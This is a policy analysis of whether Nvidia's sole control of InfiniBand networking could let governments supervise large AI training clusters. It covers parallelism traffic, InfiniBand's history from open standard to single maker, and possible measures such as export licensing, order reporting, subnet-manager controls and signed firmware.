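# Interconnect Supply as a Lever for Governing Large AI Training Clusters: InfiniBand, Nvidia and the Alternatives

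## What a training cluster needs from its network, and what makes a supply chain controllable

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that work on one model at the same time. The chips constantly exchange data through the cluster's interconnect, which consists of the links, adapters and switches between them. InfiniBand was for years the leading interconnect for AI clusters, and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, is now in effect its only developer.

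Because of this concentration, a government might be able to slow or supervise the training of the largest models through the network that connects the chips, provided that training depends on that network and buyers cannot get it elsewhere. The first condition depends on what the chips send one another and how often.

### How engineers spread a model across chips

Training repeats three steps. The chips run text through the model, work backwards to compute the gradient (about one number per parameter, showing how that parameter should change), and update the parameters. A single chip lacks the memory to do this for a large model. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, estimates that training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, not counting intermediate results. A model of 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB and one of 405 billion needs 6,480 GB, while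 Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 GB. A single chip would also be too slow. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one chip would need more than three years to train a model of just 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

Engineers therefore divide the work, in four main ways.

In data-parallel training, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. After each round the copies average their gradients, which keeps the copies identical. A common method arranges the chips in a ring, and each chip passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbour until every chip has the complete average. With *p* chips and a gradient of *M* bytes, each chip sends 2(*p*−1)/*p* × *M* bytes, which is never more than twice the size of the gradient, however many chips take part.

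Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. A chip passes its intermediate results to the next chip, and the corresponding gradients come back the other way. Only neighbours communicate, but a chip can do nothing until its input arrives.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside every layer across chips. The chips must combine their partial results several times per layer before any of them can continue.

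In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Expert parallelism places these experts on different chips, so each token's data must travel to the right chips and back, and any chip may have to send data to any other.

Avesani and colleagues calculate the traffic for a very small model (128 million parameters) spread over eight chips that process 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time. For expert parallelism, they assume the same batch and one expert per token.

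| Method | What crosses the links | How often | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per update | 256 MB gradient |
| Pipeline | Intermediate results, between neighbours | Once each way per batch | 50 MB each way |
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | Four times per layer per batch | 50 MB each time |
| Expert | Token data | Four times per expert layer per batch | About 44 MB sent by each chip each time |

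Tensor parallelism demands by far the most from the network. In the example, the chips combine 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. By the ring formula, each chip would have to send almost 60 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to keep pace, more than the 50 GB/s that a 400 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) InfiniBand link carries. According to *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), the traffic per chip also grows with the number of chips that share a layer, whereas expert traffic is capped by the number of experts each token visits.

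So engineers choose a method of parallelism to suit the speed of each link. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, which is tensor parallelism inside a server, pipeline parallelism between servers in the same "island" of fast links, and data parallelism between islands, where the network is slower. One Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs had eight islands, and the links between islands were seven times slower than the links inside them. Narayanan's lecture on large-scale training gives the mix for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Groups of 8 GPUs shared each layer, 12 such groups formed a pipeline, and 64 copies of the pipeline ran side by side, for a total of 6,144 GPUs. They reached 41% of their theoretical peak speed.

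### Why a slow network leaves chips idle

Suppose two servers each hold a copy of a model with 10 billion parameters and compute for four seconds before averaging their gradients. At two bytes per number, the gradient is 20 GB, and with two servers, each sends 20 GB. This takes 0.4 seconds over a 400 Gb/s link, so the chips sit idle about 9% of the time. Over a 10 Gb/s link it takes 16 seconds, so the chips sit idle 80% of the time and training takes about four and a half times as long as it does over the faster link.

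Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending the gradients of some layers while the chips still compute those of others. As Narayanan points out, this works best when communication takes less time than computing. In the example, perfect overlap would hide the 0.4 seconds of communication, but on the slow link the chips would still be idle for 12 of every 16 seconds. Faster servers can't go ahead without the slower ones, because every copy of the model waits for the averaged gradients.

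Avesani and colleagues measured the time spent exchanging gradients on a cluster of seven single-GPU servers joined by 10 Gb/s links. The exchange took 15% of each training step with two GPUs and 24.5% with seven, and the seven together did the work of 4.7. The model and the cluster were both tiny, so these percentages do not carry over to a modern cluster, though the researchers expect the share to rise with the number of GPUs there too.

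Serving a finished model requires less communication across the cluster than training does, because there are no gradients to average. An operator with more users can start more copies of the model, which need to exchange very little data with one another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimates that a single copy may need "only a few dozen chips".

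Traffic within a single copy of a model can still be heavy. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, calculates that their mixture-of-experts model has a theoretical limit of 67 tokens per second over 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, against about 1,200 over 900 GB/s links. Some operators also spread one copy over several servers, or process the prompt on one machine and generate the reply on another, and SemiAnalysis' *InfiniBand* notes that this puts serving traffic on the network between servers too. Serving can therefore do without fast links between groups of chips only if each group is large enough to hold a model comfortably.

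### The path from chip to chip

Data leaving a chip first reaches the scale-up network, the very fast links that join chips within a server or rack. Nvidia's version, NVLink, connects eight GPUs in a typical H100 server and 72 in the later GB200 NVL72 rack, where each chip can send 900 GB/s. Data going beyond the server or rack enters the scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, which joins servers or racks into one cluster. Market analysts use "back-end network" to cover the networks that connect AI chips to one another. The front-end network connects servers to users and storage.

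A server connects to the scale-out network through an adapter, which is a card or chip. In the H100 clusters that Patel and Nishball describe, each GPU has its own adapter and no other route into the network, so a GPU whose adapter fails loses contact with the rest of the cluster.

Copper cable is cheap and reliable but works only up to about three metres. Over longer distances, operators use optical fibre with an optical transceiver at each end, a module that turns electrical signals into light and back. In 2024, transceivers with a range of 500 metres to two kilometres could cost 2.5 times as much as those with a range of 50 metres, and longer-range ones cost at least ten times as much.

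The cable leads to a switch, a box with a switch chip that forwards data between its ports. One switch has far too few ports for a large cluster, so engineers stack switches in layers, and every layer adds switches and transceivers. Connecting 100,000 GPUs at full speed would take four layers. Patel and Nishball say no one pays for this, so large clusters consist of islands.

All these parts fail. If each link between an adapter and its switch lasts five years on average, the first link failure in a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs will come after about 26 minutes. Operators need a steady supply of spares, so a cluster already in service still depends on its suppliers to some degree.

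The last set of links connects buildings and sites. Patel and Nishball report that one major firm trained across several InfiniBand islands joined only by ordinary front-end Ethernet. The chips in each island first add their gradients together, then matching chips in different islands exchange the sums, and finally the chips within each island share the result. Google used front-end networks for all its training runs that spanned more than one group of its own chips.

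### RDMA, InfiniBand and RoCE

In ordinary networking, the operating system on each machine copies data into its own buffer before passing it on, which takes time and keeps the processor busy. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) removes that step by letting the adapter on one machine read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. InfiniBand has had RDMA from the start. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) brings it to Ethernet by running InfiniBand's transport protocol over Ethernet links.

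That transport method assumes that the network never loses data. Finn, in *InfiniBand, RoCE, and all that*, explains that a single missing packet forces the sender to resend everything after it. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III* (2026) reports that losing fewer than one packet in a million hurt performance in Meta's Ethernet cluster of 24,000 GPUs. InfiniBand and RoCE prevent such losses in different ways.

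InfiniBand uses credits to keep a sender from overflowing the receiver's buffer. Mellanox's *InfiniBand Credit-Based Link-Layer Flow-Control* (2014) explains that the receiver counts all the blocks of data that have arrived since the link started, adds the free space in its buffer, and reports the total as a limit. If 1,000 blocks have arrived and there is room for 200, the limit is 1,200, and a sender that has already sent 1,150 may send 50 more. A sender without credit waits. A lost credit message does little harm because the next one reports the updated running total.

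Ethernet switches normally drop packets when their buffers fill up. Operators of RoCE networks prevent this by turning on priority flow control, under which a switch that is running out of space sends a pause message to the device upstream. An InfiniBand sender, by contrast, needs permission before it transmits. An Ethernet pause halts all traffic of the same class, including traffic that did not cause the problem, and can trigger further pauses upstream. *Congestion-Aware Path Selection for Load Balancing in AI Clusters* (2025) lists deadlock and the spread of congestion among the results. Amazon's cloud business instead built a transport that tolerates loss, sending packets over many paths and putting them back in order on arrival.

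RoCE takes more tuning but does the same job. Finn notes that the two kinds of adapter share one programming model and differ only in how they handle the link, so a buyer who switches has to replace and retune equipment but does not have to start over on the software.

### What makes a supply chain controllable

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is a good means of governing AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies make it. Their argument is mainly about AI chips. Network equipment meets most of these criteria less well.

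*Detectability.* A cluster of tens of thousands of chips fills a large building and draws tens of megawatts, but its network has no such signature. By Patel and Nishball's figures, switches, transceivers, storage and other ancillary equipment together add only about 10% to a cluster's power needs, so an inspector would have to check sales records or go inside to detect the network. But the network is a large part of why clusters are visible at all, since chips sit together because they need fast links. Sastry and colleagues accept that spreading training over many data centres could make AI computing harder to detect.

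*Excludability.* A seller can refuse to supply a switch, just as it can refuse to supply a chip, whereas nobody can withhold a published algorithm. Refusing AI buyers is harder with Ethernet switches, because ordinary data centres use them too and a supplier would have to tell the buyers apart.

*Quantifiability.* Anyone with access can count ports and multiply by their speed, but the result is only an upper bound on what the network can do for training. Avesani and colleagues conclude that no single number, including nominal bandwidth, captures how a training run communicates, because communication also depends on the cluster's layout and how the model is divided.

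*Concentration.* Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that one company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and that another, ASML, made all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC relied on. The number of interconnect suppliers depends on the product. InfiniBand has one developer, while many vendors compete to sell Ethernet switches.

A fifth question is how quickly buyers can switch to a different product. Sastry and colleagues come close to it when they call the chip supply chain inelastic, meaning that newcomers face high barriers and output is slow to grow. But a customer cut off by the only maker of one product does not have to wait for a second maker if a different product will do. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that dominant states have power because other trading relationships are poor substitutes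 for trade with them. In their model, this power rises disproportionately as one party approaches control of an input's entire supply, and they infer that a little diversification in the right sectors adds a lot of security. Their evidence concerns finance and manufacturing between states, so it applies to network switches only by analogy, but the analogy seems a good one.

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls who gets the product. Having a single supplier makes InfiniBand a chokepoint for AI training only if it has no good substitute. A substitute could be another network technology or a training method that needs less from the network. A government's leverage also depends on how soon a substitute arrives, so it has five years of leverage if the substitute is five years away but very little if one is already on the market.

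### Two different levers

Control over interconnect could mean two things. The first is withholding equipment, where a supplier, or a government with authority over it, refuses to sell to certain buyers. Sastry and colleagues discuss this as a form of allocation and call it "a blunt tool", since it requires knowing in advance who will do harm. It has little effect on existing clusters, except when they need spare parts, and its strength depends directly on how readily buyers can substitute other equipment.

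The second lever is limiting how installed equipment is used. Sastry and colleagues sketch a version in which chips communicate at full speed within a pre-authorised group and only slowly with anything outside it. The owner could still run many kinds of work on the chips, but could not join them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model efficiently. The limit would stay with the hardware wherever it went, but it would have to be in place before the sale and withstand the owner's attempts to remove it. Sastry and colleagues call enforcement of this kind "highly speculative".

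The two levers depend on different companies. Withholding InfiniBand requires the cooperation of the company that makes it. A limit on links could be built into the AI chip itself, which would require the chipmaker's cooperation. Competition among switch makers would not defeat that limit, but a rival source of unrestricted AI chips would.

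## How InfiniBand went from many makers to one

InfiniBand began in the late 1990s as a plan to replace the PCI bus, the shared wires that connected a server's processor to its disks, network cards and other devices. Within about two years, more than 200 companies had joined the association that wrote the standard. By the end of 2019, only Mellanox still developed InfiniBand equipment, and Nvidia had agreed to buy Mellanox. How long this monopoly can serve as a lever depends on what caused it. Patents can keep competitors out for many years, but a small market may do so only until it grows.

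### Two rival designs become one standard

Devices on a PCI bus take turns on the same wires, and engineers expected the bus to limit the fastest servers. In 1998 Intel released a specification for a replacement called Next Generation I/O (input/output), which Sun Microsystems, Dell, Hitachi Data Systems, NEC and Siemens backed. The large server makers Compaq, IBM and Hewlett-Packard responded in January 1999 with a rival design, Future I/O.

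The quarrel was partly about control. A GartnerGroup analyst quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Intel, Server Vendors Agree on One I/O Standard* (1999) described the three server makers as "tired of Intel controlling their destiny". According to Tech Monitor, critics also considered Intel's design too slow for future applications, and Future I/O too expensive and too far from completion. Future I/O's backers planned to charge royalties to server makers that used it.

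The two groups agreed to merge their designs in August 1999, and Microsoft joined them. The common design, first called System I/O and later InfiniBand, replaced the shared wires with separate links joined by switches. One network could then connect a server both to its storage and to other servers. The compromise delayed the first products until 2001. The new group also changed the terms of use, saying it would charge non-members no licence fees.

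Version 1.0 of the specification came out in October 2000. It ran to 1,400 pages, and readers could download it for $20, according to ITPro Today's *Infiniband's First Coming* (2001). *InfiniBand Architecture* (Bozman and Turner, 2001), a paper from the market research firm IDC, reports that the InfiniBand Trade Association, which publishes the standard, had more than 215 member companies by January 2001.

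### The mass market fails to appear

The association initially planned for InfiniBand not only to link supercomputers but also to replace PCI inside the server, Ethernet in the machine room and Fibre Channel, the usual network for storage. IDC predicted in 2001 that 80% of servers shipped in 2004 would be ready for InfiniBand. By mid-2002, investors had put about $300 million into dozens of InfiniBand start-ups, according to IDC figures in the trade newspaper ARN.

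Then the two companies with the most influence over ordinary servers pulled back. In May 2002 Intel dropped its plans for three InfiniBand chips, although it had already begun producing samples. eWeek's *Intel Cans Infiniband Plans* (2002) describes the decision as a way to save money at a time when Intel was closing other product lines and cutting staff. It also points to faster versions of the PCI bus as alternatives. The original PCI bus ran at 133 megabytes per second, while InfiniBand ranged from 500 megabytes to 6 gigabytes. By 2002 PCI-X offered 500 megabytes per second and its planned successor would reach 4.3 gigabytes, so server makers could get much of the speed InfiniBand promised from a newer version of a part they already used.

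About two months later, Microsoft dropped its plan to support InfiniBand in the next version of Windows for servers. A Microsoft manager told ARN that customers preferred technology that worked with what they already owned, and the company chose Gigabit Ethernet and Fibre Channel instead. Information Age reported that Microsoft cited a lack of demand, and predicted that start-ups such as Banderacom, Infinicon and Mellanox would struggle to sell their products without Intel or Microsoft behind them.

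An Intel spokesman gave eWeek a different reason for the company's withdrawal, saying that so many companies now made InfiniBand products that Intel no longer needed to. This explanation suited Intel, but it had some basis. When Intel (2002) announced a programme in October to help customers try the technology, it named 16 participating companies, including Dell, IBM, Oracle, Mellanox, Topspin, Voltaire and several start-ups that are now little remembered.

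Such lists make the industry look broader than it was. Some of the 16 sold servers or software, and some that sold network equipment bought their chips from others. Topspin, for example, used Mellanox chips, according to Network Computing's *InfiniBand Gets Second Looks* (2005). So there were fewer companies that could design an InfiniBand chip than there were InfiniBand brands.

Mellanox had some advantages over the other start-ups. Former executives of Intel and the chip company Galileo founded it in Israel in May 1999, originally to develop products for Intel's Next Generation I/O. It was shipping 10 Gb/s InfiniBand products by 2001 and announced about $56 million in new investment in February 2002, three months before Intel pulled out. Intel and IBM were among its investors. The money probably helped Mellanox survive until it found customers who needed InfiniBand's speed.

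### Supercomputing keeps InfiniBand alive

Those customers built supercomputers. A weather model or a physics simulation may run on hundreds of servers that constantly wait for short messages from one another, so the delay on each message (its latency) matters as much as the volume of data. The latency of InfiniBand adapters fell from about 5 microseconds in the first generation to 1.3 by 2007 and 0.7 by 2011.

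In 2003 Virginia Tech used InfiniBand to build System X, by one estimate the third most powerful computer in the world. Microsoft's withdrawal mattered less to buyers like Virginia Tech, many of whom could use Linux instead. An industry alliance formed in 2004 to write open InfiniBand software for Linux, and Linux's developers accepted the code into the kernel in early 2005.

The TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, shows how far InfiniBand spread and how strong Ethernet remained.

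| TOP500 list | Systems using InfiniBand | Systems using Gigabit or 10 Gigabit Ethernet |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | 181 (36%) | 259 (52%) |
| November 2015 | 235 (47%) | 182 (36%) |
| June 2016 | 205 (41%) | 218 (44%) |

InfiniBand led the list for only about two years, from 2014 until June 2016. Of the 218 Ethernet systems on the June 2016 list, 176 used 10 Gb/s links, when InfiniBand offered 100 Gb/s. Many owners of large machines therefore accepted a tenth of that speed, presumably because their work did not need more or because Ethernet cost less. However, the list counts machines regardless of size, and InfiniBand's position among the most demanding systems was stronger than these totals suggest.

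Later figures for Mellanox's share are not directly comparable because they count different things. Smith (2019), in *NVIDIA To Acquire Datacenter Networking Firm Mellanox for $6.9 Billion*, reports that more than half of the TOP500 systems used Mellanox technology, including its Ethernet products. The European Commission's *Case M.9424* (2019), the decision that cleared Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, excludes Ethernet and counts only machines installed in a given year. On that basis, Mellanox had 60–70% in each year from 2016 to 2018, Intel had 20–30%, and most of the rest went to Cray, a supercomputer maker. Mellanox dominated specialised supercomputer networks, but a large share of TOP500 systems did not use one.

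### Acquisitions reduce the field

Once InfiniBand had become a niche product, larger companies began to buy the firms that specialized in it. In April 2005, the networking company Cisco announced that it would buy Topspin for about $250 million. Cisco (2005) called Topspin the leading maker of "server fabric switches", which join servers into a cluster and connect them to storage. HPCwire (2005) reports that Cisco wanted to add InfiniBand to its existing Ethernet and storage switches as demand for clusters grew.

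When Cisco bought Topspin, a leading InfiniBand switch maker became part of a company that earned far more from Ethernet. By 2010 Cisco was no longer among the main InfiniBand vendors. Some accounts say that Cisco bought Topspin to kill a technology that threatened Ethernet, but there is little evidence for this, and Cisco's public reasons suggest otherwise.

QLogic, which mainly made Fibre Channel equipment, entered the market in 2006. It paid about $109 million for PathScale and about $60 million for SilverStorm, which designed InfiniBand products.

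In November 2010 Mellanox agreed to buy Voltaire, the other market leader, for about $218 million, and completed the purchase in February 2011. Mellanox had started as a chip company and moved into complete network systems by 2009, so Voltaire's switches suited its plans. The merger left QLogic as the only other significant vendor.

In January 2012 Intel bought QLogic's InfiniBand business for $125 million. Intel had dropped its own InfiniBand chips ten years earlier, but it now hoped to supply the network as well as the processors for supercomputers.

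These deals were small for the industry. In 2000, near the height of the dot-com boom, QLogic had paid about $1.7 billion in shares for a maker of Fibre Channel switches. The prices suggest that buyers saw InfiniBand as a useful speciality with limited sales, and a market that small could not support many companies designing their own chips.

### One supplier since 2012, or since 2019?

Accounts differ on when InfiniBand was left with one supplier. Some give 2012 and others 2019, and both dates are defensible because they refer to different events.

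Intel's purchase in 2012 left Mellanox as the only independent InfiniBand supplier. Intel still competed with Mellanox, but it used QLogic's technology as the basis for a new product, Omni-Path, which it began delivering in early 2016. Omni-Path ran at 100 Gb/s, like the InfiniBand of the time, and its engineers worked on support for the same programming interface. But Intel owned the design, and the European Commission found very little interoperability between the parts of different specialised networks, so a customer who chose Omni-Path could not expect to mix it with InfiniBand in one network.

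Observers often grouped them together anyway. In March 2019, ZDNet's *Nvidia acquires chipmaker Mellanox* still described Intel and Mellanox as the main players in the InfiniBand market.

That changed in July 2019, when Intel cancelled the second generation of Omni-Path, which would have run at 200 Gb/s, and stopped development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Cancels Omni-Path 200 Fabric and Stops Development*, Intel continued to support the first generation but reportedly built it only to order. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, therefore says that by 2019 Mellanox was the only company still releasing InfiniBand products. In December 2019, the Commission put Mellanox's share of a market limited to InfiniBand at 100%.

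The Commission attributed Omni-Path's weakness mainly to its lower speed. Intel had nothing faster than 100 Gb/s, while Mellanox had released 200 Gb/s InfiniBand, which was used by 31% of the new InfiniBand systems on the November 2019 TOP500 list. Most of the customers the Commission asked had not considered Omni-Path suitable even before Intel gave it up. These customers had all bought Mellanox's InfiniBand for their GPU clusters, so their answers probably understate Omni-Path's appeal. Omni-Path did have buyers, with 20–30% of new specialised supercomputer networks, but evidently too few to persuade Intel to pay for another generation.

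In September 2020 Intel passed Omni-Path to a new company, Cornelis Networks, which Intel's investment arm helped to fund. In 2021 Cornelis announced a successor, Omni-Path Express, with new software for the existing hardware. Cornelis competes with InfiniBand but does not make it.

Oracle might have become another exception. It held about 10% of Mellanox's shares from 2010 and used InfiniBand inside its database machines, and in 2016 the press reported that it was designing its own InfiniBand hardware. The Commission's 2019 figure of 100% for Mellanox implies that Oracle never became a second source for other buyers.

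### Nvidia buys Mellanox

Mellanox was under pressure from shareholders before the sale. Starboard Value, an investment fund known for demanding changes at companies it invests in, bought 10.7% of the shares in November 2017 and criticised how much Mellanox spent on research and development. Starboard won two board seats in 2018.

A first potential buyer suggested $102 a share in August or September of that year. Globes' *Seven cos in bidding war pushed up Mellanox's price*, which draws on Mellanox's report to its shareholders, reports that seven companies then made inquiries and that four of them, including Nvidia, examined Mellanox's books and made bids. Globes names Intel, Microsoft and the chipmaker Xilinx among the candidates, but the shareholder report identifies Nvidia's rivals only by letters. Nvidia first bid $105. A competitor had bid $122.50 by early March 2019, and Nvidia won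 with $125.

Nvidia had clear technical reasons for its interest in Mellanox. Its servers already contained Mellanox adapters (the DGX-2, a server with 16 GPUs, had eight InfiniBand adapters), and Mellanox equipment connected Summit and Sierra, two leading American supercomputers that ran on Nvidia chips. Customers were starting to train AI models on many servers at once, and Smith writes that Nvidia wanted to develop high-performance networks itself so that its processors would work better in large systems.

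Intel had reasons to bid too, but ZDNet thought regulators might object, since Intel was Mellanox's main competitor. If Intel had won, it would have owned both Omni-Path and InfiniBand. Nvidia had no competing network, and the Commission found no overlap between its products and Mellanox's.

Histories date the purchase to either 2019 or 2020 because regulators took more than a year to approve it. Nvidia and Mellanox signed the agreement, worth about $6.9 billion, on 10 March 2019 and announced it the next day. The American waiting period ended in May without conditions. AIwire's *Nvidia-Mellanox $6.8B Deal Gets EU Clearance* (2019) reports that Europe and Mexico had also approved the purchase by December, leaving only China. The Chinese regulator approved it in April 2020 with conditions that it later accused Nvidia of violating, according to heise online's *China*. Nvidia completed the purchase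 on 27 April 2020, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA acquires Mellanox* (2020).

From that date, InfiniBand had no independent supplier. In its last quarter as a separate company, Mellanox reported that InfiniBand sales had risen 27% in a year, with strong demand from large AI systems. Its sales of Ethernet adapters had risen 112%.

### An open standard with one maker

None of these events gave Mellanox an exclusive right to make InfiniBand. The Commission classes it as an open standard, like Ethernet, and the main software for it is open source. The InfiniBand Trade Association still publishes new versions of the standard. In October 2023, when Nvidia was already the only InfiniBand developer, the association released the specification for XDR, a generation that carries 800 Gb/s over a standard four-lane link.

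An open specification can still involve patents. Al Bawaba's *IBM launches Infiniband architecture in 4x flavor* (2000) reports that the InfiniBand chips IBM announced that year used a data encoding scheme on which IBM held a patent. The 1999 promise of no licence fees did not necessarily cover every patent a manufacturer might need. But this patent belonged to IBM, not Mellanox, and it did not prevent other companies from making InfiniBand equipment. The standard also moved to a different encoding for its faster links in 2011. Mellanox may well have held important patents on its own chips, but these would protect its designs, not the standard.

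Intel is better evidence against the patent explanation. After 2012 it had QLogic's technology, experienced engineers and far more money than Mellanox. It could have kept making InfiniBand products but preferred a design it owned, then abandoned that design when it fell behind. Since even Intel gave up, the main obstacle was probably the cost of keeping pace relative to the available sales.

That cost recurs with every generation. A standard InfiniBand link carried 100 Gb/s in 2014, 200 in 2018 and 400 in 2022, and each step required new adapters and switch chips. A company that misses one step is left with an outdated product, as Intel was. The leader can spread the expense over most of the market's sales, while a newcomer must spend a similar amount before it has any customers.

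The InfiniBand specification is open, but the need for compatible parts still makes it harder for new suppliers to enter the market. Ethernet buyers often combine adapters from one company with switches from another, so a new supplier can start with a single good part. The Commission found that suppliers almost always sell InfiniBand and similar networks as complete systems of adapters, switches, cables and software. A new InfiniBand maker would probably have to offer all of these at once. It would also have to match features that some customers told the Commission nobody could yet replicate, including very low latency and special support for MPI, the standard that supercomputer programs use to exchange messages.

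Nvidia argued during the merger review that entry was fairly easy because companies that had left InfiniBand for Ethernet still had the knowledge to return, but the Commission disagreed. Competitors told it that building a network to rival Mellanox's would take at least three years and cost much more than Nvidia claimed, and several cited Intel's Omni-Path as a warning. Some of these companies also competed with Nvidia in processors, so they had an interest in making Mellanox look powerful. Still, Intel's experience makes their estimate plausible.

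The monopoly could therefore give a government roughly three years of leverage, but only over buyers with no alternative, and even in 2019 some buyers had one. Cray had developed a network called Slingshot, which the American government's first three exascale supercomputers (machines that can do a billion billion calculations per second) were due to use. Atos and Fujitsu also had their own networks. But all three companies sold these networks only inside their own machines, and server makers told the Commission that it would take more than two or three years to make Slingshot or Atos's network generally available.

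Most operators of AI chips did not use InfiniBand. The Commission calculated that servers with Mellanox InfiniBand accounted for no more than 30% of Nvidia's data-centre GPU revenue in 2018. The share was probably higher among the largest training clusters, and many respondents regarded InfiniBand as the only suitable network for complex AI training. They said even Ethernet with RDMA was too slow to respond, and most did not expect any Ethernet product to compete successfully within two or three years.

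Mellanox had helped narrow that gap. Nvidia told the Commission that Mellanox had brought RDMA to Ethernet through RoCE and, because customers wanted it, had made the technology open source so that other Ethernet suppliers could use it. The respondents' forecast was correct for the period they had in mind, but after 2023 InfiniBand began losing its lead in AI clusters to Ethernet.

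## What a single supplier could be made to do, and by whom

If buyers had no alternative to InfiniBand, every company that wanted to join thousands of AI chips into one cluster would have to buy its adapters and switches from Nvidia. A government with authority over Nvidia could then order it to refuse some buyers, sell only under licence, report large orders, find out who its customers are, or build limits into the equipment.

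### Refusing and licensing sales

The simplest order to give a supplier is to refuse sales. Licensing is more flexible because officials review each sale and can attach conditions, such as a maximum cluster size. It also gives officials information even if they approve every application, since each applicant has to state who is buying and why.

In its report for the quarter ending 26 July 2026, Nvidia warns investors that the US government may restrict exports of "high-speed network interconnects" to stop buyers from building large clusters for frontier training.

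Neither measure would shut down an existing network, though its owner would still need spare parts. If links last five years on average, as Patel and Nishball assume, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would have about 3,200 link failures a year. Some of these would be in cables or transceivers, which other companies also make, and an owner who expected to lose access could stockpile adapters and switches.

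### Reporting orders and identifying buyers

A reporting rule would require Nvidia to notify the government of any order above a certain size. Adapters would be convenient to count because a typical H100 cluster has one for each GPU. The number of switches would also show something about the cluster's design. In a three-layer network that runs at full speed throughout, each adapter uses five switch ports: two in the bottom layer, two in the middle and one at the top. With 64-port switches, 16,000 adapters need 5 × 16,000 / 64 = 1,250 switches. A buyer who ordered far fewer would probably be planning to divide the cluster into separate groups of GPUs or connect those groups with slower links.

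Much of this information would duplicate Nvidia's chip sales records. Network orders would add the most when the buyer used another company's AI chips, or when officials wanted to know whether a large batch of chips would work together. A company that bought 16,000 GPUs and very few adapters could serve many users but would struggle to train one large model.

Buyers could split an order among subsidiaries and resellers to stay under the threshold. A sole supplier could add the pieces together, which competing suppliers could do only by pooling their records. But the supplier would have to know who finally received the equipment, and often it would not. Hewlett-Packard and Dell, for example, each provided more than 10% of Mellanox's revenue in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and both sell computer systems to their own customers. And cloud companies rent clusters to users who never deal with Nvidia. The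 rule would therefore have to cover resellers and cloud companies too.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer suspected of diverting restricted chips to China, show that a supplier may know little about a customer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not recall how many AI chips the company had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, or what checks Nvidia had made. The committee chose these points to criticise Huang, and Nvidia's sales staff may know details that he does not.

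ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026) reports testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, that the company did not begin checking where its products were after delivery until 2025. After the Malaysian government kept Nvidia out of one site, Teter put Megaspeed on a no-sell list. He could not remember how many servers Nvidia had failed to account for. Those servers contained AI chips, which governments already watch closely, so switches and adapters would probably be harder to trace.

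Nvidia could hand over its sales records for equipment already sold, but these would not show resales. An inspector would have to visit the data centre and compare the equipment there with the records. That comparison would be fairly easy for InfiniBand, because every device carries a permanent 64-bit identifier.

### What the equipment can enforce

The network's owner controls most of the InfiniBand features that look useful to a regulator. Nvidia keeps some control after a sale only through signed firmware.

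*The subnet manager.* A basic InfiniBand network, called a subnet, needs a subnet manager, a program that runs on a server or a switch. The manager queries port after port until it has found every adapter and switch and read their identifiers. It gives each device a short local address, works out routes, and writes into every switch a table showing which port leads to which address. It then repeats the search to detect additions and failures. The manager can also divide the subnet into partitions by giving each port a list of keys. Ports discard packets whose key does not match.

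So one program, the subnet manager, holds a full inventory of the network and controls which machines can communicate. But the owner runs that program and can use a modified copy of an open-source version, OpenSM. An inspector could ask for the inventory, though a dishonest owner could edit it first. To make the subnet manager a means of control, Nvidia would have to redesign its switches and adapters to accept instructions only from an approved manager. Existing equipment would still accept instructions from the owner's manager.

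*Address limits.* Local addresses have 16 bits, which gives 65,536 values. The standard reserves zero and everything from 49,152 upwards, mostly for messages to groups of devices, which leaves 49,151 addresses for individual devices. Each adapter port and each switch needs at least one address. The three-layer network described above has 5 switches for every 64 adapters, so *N* adapters need at least *N* + 5*N*/64 addresses, which limits the network to about 45,600 adapters.

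That is more than the 32,000 GPUs in Meta's design, and operators can connect even more in two ways. First, they can join several subnets with an InfiniBand router, which uses a second, 128-bit address so that each subnet can reuse the same local addresses. Second, they can build parallel networks. If every server has eight GPUs and eight adapters, the first adapter in each server can join one network, the second another, and so on. Eight networks of 45,600 adapters each would connect about 365,000 GPUs, with NVLink carrying data between networks inside the servers. The address limit affects how engineers arrange a cluster but does not cap its size. A regulator who wanted to cap cluster size would need equipment that could detect both routers and parallel networks.

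Recent Nvidia adapters install an update to their firmware, the built-in software that runs them, only if it carries Nvidia's digital signature. Newer models also check the signature when they start. These checks protect customers against tampering, but they also make it hard for owners to remove a restriction by writing their own firmware. Nvidia could therefore ship new adapters with firmware that, for example, slowed traffic once an adapter was exchanging data with more than a set number of others.

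Owners of existing adapters could decline the update. They would miss later bug fixes and security patches, but that is a weak penalty for a company determined to train a large model. Nvidia could have more power over future equipment if it designed adapters to stop working unless they received a new signed licence every few months. But a stolen signing key or a fault in the renewal system could then shut down ordinary customers' networks.

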